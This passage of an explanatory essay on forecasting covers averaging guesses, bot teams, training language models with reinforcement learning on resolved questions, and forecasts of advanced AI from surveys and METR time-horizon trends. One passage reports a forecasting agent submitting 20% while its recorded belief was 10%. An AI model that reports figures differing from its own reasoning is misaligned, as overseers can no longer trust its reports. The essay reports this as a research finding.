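| Immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, but averaging the two cut the first guess's squared error by 8% when the second guess was made immediately and by 18% when it was made three weeks later. These figures suggest that the errors in the two guesses, including any steady bias, had a correlation of about 0.70 with no delay and 0.55 after three weeks. Waiting probably helped because people remembered their first answer less well. Steegen and colleagues ran preregistered replications of both versions with students in Leuven and found the benefit each time.

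But *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a summary of research by Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem, reports that the average of many guesses from one person is hardly ever better than the average of two guesses from different people. Averaging the guesses of two people with independent errors of the same size would halve the squared error. So if averaging one person's many guesses cannot reduce it by more than half, at least half of her squared error must come from error that repeats in every guess.

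Some reasoning can make a second guess more useful to average with the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and use this new perspective to guess again. Averaging each student's two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for the first group and 4.1 for the second. Averaging with another student's guess improved it by 7.1.

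The instruction worked by putting the two guesses on opposite sides of the truth more often. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either guess. The two guesses fell on opposite sides 7.9% of the time for students who just repeated the task, 13.6% for those who argued against themselves, and 17.6% for pairs of different students.

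Critics replied that Herzog and Hertwig's measure, each student's median gain, favoured the instruction, because a student who gives the same answer twice gains nothing on that question. The difference between the groups disappeared with measures that repeated answers do not affect. The safest reading is that averaging helps only if people change their answer, and that a reason to doubt the first answer is one way to get them to do so. Herzog and Hertwig also report similar gains when people forecast the parties' results in the 2007 Swiss election, once from their own point of view and once from that of someone unlike them.

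### Teams of bots

Averaging repeated runs of a language model, like averaging repeated guesses from one person, removes only the scatter between them. Averaging forecasts from different models could also remove some of each model's consistent errors, if the models are good enough and make different mistakes.

In Metaculus's tournaments, combining too many bots made the forecasts worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against a team of professional forecasters, where 0 means equal accuracy. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores worsened beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. Metaculus had picked the best bots using separate questions, so the small teams' advantage does not come only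 from selecting bots that happened to do well on the questions being scored.

A little algebra shows why adding a bot can hurt. If a second forecaster's typical error is *k* times the first's, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging the two beats the first alone only if

*k*² + 2*rk* < 3.

If their errors are independent, the second forecaster can be up to 73% worse than the first and still help. The limit falls to 30% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% at 0.9. Many of the bots probably make similar errors. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring, using different models but mostly the same prompt. Each of those 62 counts separately in the median of all the bots.

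Giving agents different roles does not guarantee useful variety either. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, compared agents with different roles and information with copies of a single agent. Over 4,130 forecasts, the varied group had a pooled Brier score of 0.0225, compared with 0.0275 for the copies. But Jozefiak traced the result to a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15, and a constant forecast did as well as either group. This is only one blogger's experiment, but it illustrates how a shared mistake can matter more than differences between the agents.

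### What debate adds to an average

Discussion can make each forecaster more accurate while making the group less so. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes how gains in individual accuracy compete with losses in the diversity of predictions. For example, two people working alone might give 50% and 90% to an event that later happens. Their individual Brier scores average 0.13, and their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If they then talk and both settle on 65%, the average individual score improves to about 0.12, but the group's score worsens to the same level because they no longer have any disagreement to average out.

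Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people see one another's estimates of factual quantities. The estimates grew more alike and people became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Members of the Good Judgment Project's teams did better than this, at least individually. Among untrained forecasters, working in a team improved the typical member's Brier score by about 0.04. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people who had never spoken to one another produced a score about 0.05 better than the typical individual's. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't show which method is better, but they suggest that averaging can provide much of the accuracy a team member gains from discussion.

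The two gains also overlap. When Satopää and colleagues combined forecasts from people on the same team, averaging had less noise left to remove. But discussion can add information, which an average tends to lose. If the tenth forecaster tells the other nine that the bill has been signed, they can check this and move to 95%, but if she tells them only her number, they can't tell whether she has read something or is overconfident.

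It therefore seems best for forecasters to write down a probability privately, share their evidence and reasons, revise privately, and average the results. Writing down the first estimates preserves their independent views in case the discussion makes their forecasts worse. One electronics company similarly separated sharing facts from forecasting. A dedicated team gathered information from finance, operations and marketing, then asked every department to forecast demand from the same material.

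### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

Sometimes the right combined forecast is more extreme than any individual's. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters have each found a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and forecast 90%. If the two had found the same piece of evidence, such as by reading the same article, 75% would be right.

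In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) worked out how far to push an average forecast toward 0% or 100%, given how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The more it overlaps, the smaller the push should be. Pushing too little and answering 75% when the true chance is 90% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, as does pushing too far and answering 90% when the true chance is 75%.

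A common shortcut is to push every average away from 50%, but this can move a forecast the wrong way when the base rate is low. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters each have separate evidence that triples the odds. Each will say 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 50%, but the shortcut would lower the average below 25%. The average should be pushed away from the forecast everyone would have made before finding any evidence of their own, which in this case is 10%.

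### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

A more drastic way to remove noise is to replace the forecaster with a formula. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists looked at the personality test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the test scores that reproduced the psychologist's judgments as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the models. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31.

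The model can win because it applies the psychologist's own policy every time, without tiredness or distraction. Let *R* be the correlation between the judge and the model of the judge, *m* the correlation between the model and the outcomes, and *c* the correlation between the outcomes and whatever in the judgments the model leaves out. Then

judge's correlation with the outcomes = *mR* + *c*√(1 − *R*²).

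If the part left out is pure noise, *c* is zero and the judge does worse than the model. With *m* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8, for example, the judge's correlation is 0.40. To match the model, she would need a *c* of about 0.17, a third of *m*. So the judge beats the model only when her departures from her usual policy reflect a good deal of real knowledge.

Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth reviewed 249 judgment tasks from 86 articles in 2008 and found that models of people's judgments were, on average, more accurate than the people themselves. But such a model removes only the judge's inconsistency, so if the judge gives too much weight to a confident manner, the model will too.

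In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes asked how much a formula's weights matter. He compared models of judges with three other kinds of formula, whose weights were random except for their sign, equal, or fitted to actual outcomes and tested on new cases. The table shows how well each formula's predictions correlated with the outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
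|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges or better, so the judges' weights added little beyond the choice of variables and the direction of each one's effect. Equal weights beat the judges in every comparison. These comparisons used correlations, and a formula that ranks cases well still needs calibrating before anyone can read its output as a probability.

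### Simple and complex methods

Fitted weights did much better than equal weights for the 861 psychiatric patients, but worse for the roughly one hundred graduate students. With so few cases, fitting adjusts the weights to chance variation in the data as well as to real patterns.

Methods for combining forecasts can also add noise. Satopää and colleagues tested three adjustments to an average: favouring recent forecasts, favouring accurate and active forecasters, and recalibrating the result. Recalibration alone did nearly as well as all three together. For events further off, it sometimes added noise, apparently by treating irrelevant variation as information. The *Forecasting* review describes the simple average as surprisingly robust.

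In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complexity increased error by 27% on average. Both men had long argued for simple methods, and what counts as complex is partly a matter of opinion.

Complex methods have done better in later competitions. In a 2018 contest to forecast 100,000 series of numbers, most of the best entries were combinations of standard statistical methods, and pure machine learning methods did badly. But the winner, which combined a standard method with a neural network, beat a simple combination by nearly 10%. Two years later, a machine learning method won a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, beating the best standard method by more than 20%. The entrants had tens of thousands of related sales series to learn from. Forecasters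 have no comparable data on coups or treaties, so these results are little evidence of how well complex methods would forecast political events.

### When to overrule the rule

A rule can't account for anything outside its inputs. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In the same way, the 20% base rate for a clash in the China Seas stopped mattering once the fisherman had stabbed the officer.

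People see broken-leg exceptions too often. Suppose the formula gives 90%, and a real exception would lower the chance to 2%. A forecaster who switches to 2% whenever she thinks she has found an exception will improve her average score only if she is right more than half the time. If she is right in 30% of such cases, her best forecast for them is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 90%, or about 64%.

A good reason to override the formula is usually a verifiable fact that would settle the question almost by itself and that the formula does not already include. A general feeling that this case is different is rarely enough. Smaller considerations may still justify a small adjustment, as in AuditForecast.

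Rules also fail when the relationships they rely on change. An admissions formula that uses test scores will become less accurate if coaching spreads and applicants' scores stop reflecting their ability. A forecaster looking for exceptional "broken leg" cases could miss this change because no single applicant looks unusual. She would do better to record both the formula's probability and her own each time, and compare their accuracy as the questions resolve.

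## Learning from resolved questions

A forecaster can learn how far to trust her reasoning by comparing her past forecasts with the outcomes. She may not be able to tell as she writes, because good and bad arguments can seem equally convincing. One measure of how far to trust her reasoning is the share *k* from the break-even condition.

### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals can trust their quick judgments. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

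On this view, intuition is a form of recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature. A share trader has no such cues to learn, because the price would already reflect any useful public information.

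An environment can be regular and still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the same kinds of bet are favourable every night, so she improves with practice.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions for some tasks but not others. Forecasters predict everyday temperature and rain better than hail, presumably in part because hail gives them fewer chances to learn. Sport offers plenty of quick results, but people can fail to learn from them. For example, baseball scouts and managers often neglected important facts about players and gave too much weight to their appearance.

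People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century doctor felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would soon develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

Geopolitics is the hardest case. In Philip Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Their conclusion does not cover the Good Judgment Project, which began two years after they wrote. Most of its questions resolved within months, and its best forecasters did much better than the base rate. But an analyst who gets good feedback on next month's vote may feel just as sure about the next decade, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy,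 Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn it.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project's training took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes all four years of the experiment, in which trained and untrained volunteers chose from 100 to 150 questions a year.

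The project ran two courses in its first year. One taught people to reason with probabilities by finding comparison classes, averaging estimates, using statistical models, treating historical trends with care, and watching for common biases. The other taught them to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes, imagine the best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up. The project later merged the courses and added advice on searching for information, updating forecasts, reviewing them after questions resolved, and deciding which questions deserved effort. From the third year it also taught some political science, such as how to work out who holds power and what they want.

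The table gives average Brier scores on the halved scale, for people who answered more than 30 questions.

| Year and course | People (untrained, trained) | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152, 119 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 152, 113 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194, 205 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 12% |
| 3, expanded | 116, 97 | 0.170 | 0.160 | 6% |
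| 4, expanded | 131, 102 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour of training. In the fourth year, the trained group reported spending no more time on forecasting than the untrained group (3.7 hours a week against 4.1), so they seem to have used their time differently. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, although in the model of bias, information and noise, most of the gain for individuals came from less noise.

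It is harder to say which lessons mattered. The scenario course worked as well as the probability course, so base rates can't fully explain the improvement. The warnings about bias, which both courses included, may have caused much of it, or any serious instruction may have made people more careful.

The boxes that trained forecasters ticked in the fourth year covered all the taught principles, not just comparison classes. Forecasts that cited a comparison class averaged 0.17 on the paper's scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked and 0.49 for those of untrained people. Forecasts that cited a statistical model also scored well (0.26), while the political principles as a group had no detectable link with accuracy. Forecasts that cited a review of past results scored worst, at 1.04, probably because people write such reviews after they have been wrong.

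Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so these differences may partly reflect differences between the questions. A question about missile tests has an obvious comparison class and may be easier than a question that lacks one. Forecasters cited comparison classes in only 580 of 6,714 explanations.

Experience alone did not help, even though forecasters could see their own scores and rankings. In the second year, untrained people who had already taken part scored 0.195, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse than newcomers (0.180 against 0.165). The project had moved its best forecasters to elite teams, which would make the veterans' average slightly worse, but a year of results also gives a forecaster little evidence about her calibration. If she says 80% on 25 questions and is perfectly calibrated, the share that happens will typically miss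 80% by about 8 percentage points, so she can hardly tell whether she should have said 70%. The course taught lessons from decades of research that people could not have learned from one year of their own results.

### One round of training for a language model

A language model can work through thousands of resolved questions in a few days. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the better answers. For forecasts, the reward can be the negative Brier score, since lower Brier scores are better.

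A model might make four attempts at a question whose true chance is 50%, and forecast 30%, 50%, 60% and 90%. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the group average, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The table shows each forecast's reward minus the group average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average of the two |
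|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.26 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| 50% | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 90% | +0.22 | −0.43 | −0.11 |

The correct forecast of 50% has the best average score. It earns −0.25 whether or not the event happens, while the 90% forecast earns −0.01 half the time, when the event happens, and −0.81 the other half. But the event has only one outcome, so the model learns from only one of the two middle columns. If the event happens, training most strongly encourages the 90% forecast, along with all the reasoning that led to it, and slightly discourages the correct one.

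These errors cancel out over many questions, but slowly. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it would take about 780 such questions to show reliably that 50% is a better forecast than 60%.

A standard version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the problem worse by also dividing each adjustment by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that is 0.17 if the event happens and 0.27 if it does not, so the division weakens the lesson from the 90% forecast's large miss. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what probability such training favours. For a yes-or-no question with a true chance *q*, it is approximately

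(*q*/*σ*₁) / (*q*/*σ*₁ + (1 − *q*)/*σ*₀),

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards if the event happens and if it does not. If the four attempts are typical of the model's answers, this gives 61% for an event with a 50% chance. Leaving out the division removes the distortion. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the division had worse Brier scores, mainly because of poor calibration, but chose the right outcome about as often.

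### How much the noise matters

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) isolated the effect of noisy outcomes using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance and randomly drew a result of 0 or 100, as if an event had happened or not. A third copy earned reward only for using the correct format.

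After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75% right, the second averaged 65% over several runs, and the third got about 67.5%. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful. But the gap between 65% and 67.5% is only as large as the typical variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that the model learned nothing useful from 512 random outcomes. In another experiment, which used real resolved questions, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

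However, Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that these experiments had used the division by the standard deviation, which weakens their results. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that training on outcomes cannot work.

Training on an estimate of the probability instead of the outcome can reduce the noise. Levy rewarded models for matching Polymarket prices on 512 questions, and a very small model learned to match the prices better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This doesn't show that the small model's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and a model that learns to copy a market is unlikely to beat it.

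Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model according to who won the game failed and corrupted its chain of thought. Rewarding it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions made it as well calibrated as the betting market. This method needs many similar past cases, which are not available for coups.

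### Training on more questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a large number of training questions to overcome the noise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a larger experiment, added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. The model was trained on each question once, in date order, with headlines from before the forecast date. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

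| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The model scored 0.199 when trained on only the first 10,000 questions. The score improved to 0.190 when the researchers both added questions and combined several answers, so the improvement may be due as much to averaging as to further learning. The market still scored much better.

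Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones. Bad reasoning has a good chance of picking the right side of a yes-or-no question, but it will rarely produce the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 open-ended questions, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give one answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

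The choice of reward mattered here too. With a Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. This reward gave little incentive to guess, since a correct answer at 10% confidence earned only 0.19, compared with 1 at full confidence. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced that share to about 4% and improved both accuracy and the Brier score. On 302 test questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

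Using more questions did not make up for failing to check them. Over 40% of the questions that had passed an earlier filter still contained their own answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved its forecasts more than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

### Better reasoning or better probabilities

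A model may score better after training only because it has learned to give less extreme forecasts, an adjustment that a simple formula could have made. A better score therefore does not prove that the model reasons better.

Ye and colleagues' experiment with AlphaBet, an agent that searches and reads news before forecasting, provides the best evidence on this. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. On 230 later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Both Brier scores use the older, higher scale, on which giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771.

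The researchers then saved the articles the agent found before training and those it found after, and had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| After training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Both the search and the forecasting improved, but about four fifths of the gain came from making better forecasts from the same articles. The articles found after training also helped two other models, by 0.011 and 0.012, so they were somewhat more informative in general.

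More than half of the gain in forecasting appeared even without articles. In that condition, the untrained model did worse than it would have by assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and the trained model did about as well. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to give less extreme probabilities when it knew little. But making every forecast less extreme wouldn't change which outcome the model ranks first, so the rise in accuracy suggests that the training did more than that.

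In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model that runs its own searches. With training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They describe this as learning when not to search. But calibration error fell by a similar proportion, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a version with no search at all, so better searching is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. The untrained model also answered only 79% of the questions, against almost 100% for the trained one, so the calibration errors before and after training cover different sets of questions.

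The trained agent's Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254. This narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but was no better than answering 50% every time, while the market scored 0.189. The test excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain, which made it harder. Still, the agent had learned to make less confident forecasts without learning to forecast these events well.

One of its forecasts shows how little the reward depends on the reasoning. In June 2026 the agent was asked to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions, found an article from August 2024, and considered whether he would change his approach if elected. Its recorded belief fell from 15% to 10%, but it submitted 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04 even though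 the reasoning was almost two years out of date.

Training on outcomes can also damage the written reasoning. When Turtel and colleagues trained models without safeguards, some of the reasoning mixed Chinese and English or broke off mid-sentence, and they had to add penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. Singh and colleagues prevented such damage by blocking the training from adjusting the reasoning text. They also trained a version that answered without written reasoning, and it matched the betting market's calibration. A simple table of past win rates had the same Brier score, so reasoning may have had little to add.

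### Which questions to learn from

Because single outcomes are noisy, both people and models need many resolved questions to learn from, and those questions have to resolve soon enough for the lessons to be useful. A forecaster can learn a little more from each event by forecasting it on several dates. Ye and colleagues compared this with using one date per event, keeping the same 1,028 events and the same number of training steps. Using several dates improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gain on forecasts made more than two weeks before an event was settled. Forecasting one event on four dates is still less useful than forecasting four separate events.

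The training questions should also resemble those the model will later forecast. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus did not improve, so they added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training. Their method did not carry over well to agents either. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air on articles chosen in advance. When the trained model could then search for itself, it used its tools less than the untrained model and had a worse Brier score, 0.765 against 0.731.

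Calibration seems to carry over to new subjects more easily. Chandak and colleagues' model also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science that were not part of its training. A forecaster might likewise learn from sports or elections how sure she should be before she says 80%, but she would still have to learn which evidence matters in a new subject. A way of reasoning deserves the most trust when it has scored well on many similar questions that resolved soon after the forecasts, a record that forecasts of advanced AI mostly lack.

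## Reasoned forecasts of advanced AI and how they have fared

An AI timeline gives the probability that AI will reach a stated level of ability by various dates. A forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of doing every office job better than people by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Such forecasts are much harder to judge than the ones discussed so far. There is no base rate for an event that has never happened, and people disagree about whether to compare it with electricity, the moon landing or the tests that AI has already passed. The arguments usually depend on many steps, and a forecaster may wait decades to learn whether she was right.

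Some of the forecasts are also conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, states that its dates assume developers go as fast as technically feasible. The group admits it had been unclear about this before. If governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

Researchers can run some checks on these forecasts before the outcomes are known. They can ask about the same event in different words, measure how much forecasters' predicted dates change between updates, and score the same people on shorter-term questions that have already resolved.

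### Two descriptions of full automation

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times. It asked some of them when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The Manifold prediction market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* give the researchers' median dates for a 50% chance.

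| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Some researchers may have been thinking of jobs in which customers would prefer a person, but the definition covers only what machines could do.

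Nearly 2,800 researchers took part in 2023, enough to average out most of the random differences between individuals, so the gap must come largely from the wording. A larger survey would not remove this shared error. Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability for a given year than when asked for the year for a given probability.

The choice of question can change the headline forecast a lot. The question about tasks gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. If the true chance by the late 2040s were 35%, forecasting either 20% or 50% would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.02.

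The medians also move in ways that news about AI does not easily explain. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. A year later, the date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, so some movement was reasonable, but the same news should not have had such different effects on two nearly identical questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own subject.

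Readers can misinterpret even a clear number if they mistake what it measures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. The report originally gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched reality, and their average answer was 23%. An expert who is almost sure that progress will be slow could still expect a quarter of her colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

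### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to forecast advanced AI with a calculation instead of impressions. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. Her forecast was the date when developers could afford the required computation.

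The requirement was the hardest part to estimate. Cotra compared it with several biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations) and the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹). She gave each estimate some weight and arrived at a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

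How much the requirement matters depends on how fast affordable computation grows. If it grows threefold a year, including gains from better algorithms, crossing the 17 orders of magnitude between the two estimates would take about 36 years. At thirteenfold a year, the rate a more recent model assumes for 2026, it would take about 15 years.

Decomposition should help with this kind of problem, because hardly anyone could guess the date directly and researchers had good data on prices and spending. But the data could do little to narrow the requirement, which was about as uncertain as the date itself. Cotra's breakdown showed where the uncertainty lay but didn't remove much of it.

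### Extending METR's trend line

Another way to forecast is to measure what models can do and extend the trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run each model about eight times on each task, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the experts took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, although the model itself may need only minutes.

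The trend has become steeper. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

Turning the trend into a date requires choosing a horizon that counts as advanced AI. Then

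time to the target = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon).

Going from a horizon of five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 8.6 doublings. That is about three years if the horizon doubles every four months and five years if it doubles every seven. Raising the target to three working years adds only six months at the faster rate. The doubling time therefore matters most, as long as some finite task length corresponds to advanced AI.

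The doubling time is also the best-measured part. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would move the forecast date by about five months.

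However, a steady doubling of task length need not mean a steady rise in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute to 30-minute tasks were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

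Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which was still too few for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that same month, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case the trend had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

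A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend measured mainly on work that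 a program can check may not reliably predict when AI will choose good research projects.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its supporting models extended METR's time-horizon trend to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms an AI company's best engineers. In some of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

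In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique that objected strongly to this curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which can never exceed 10*T*. The table shows how long it would take to reach a 2,000-hour horizon if the first doubling took five months.

| Starting horizon (invented figures) | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
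|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 43 months | 30 months |
| 18 seconds | 93 months | 43 months |

If the first model is a thousand times less capable, the date is 50 months later with the constant trend but only 13 months later with the accelerating one. The shape of the curve can therefore determine the date almost regardless of what AI can do now. METR's data were too sparse to establish that shape.

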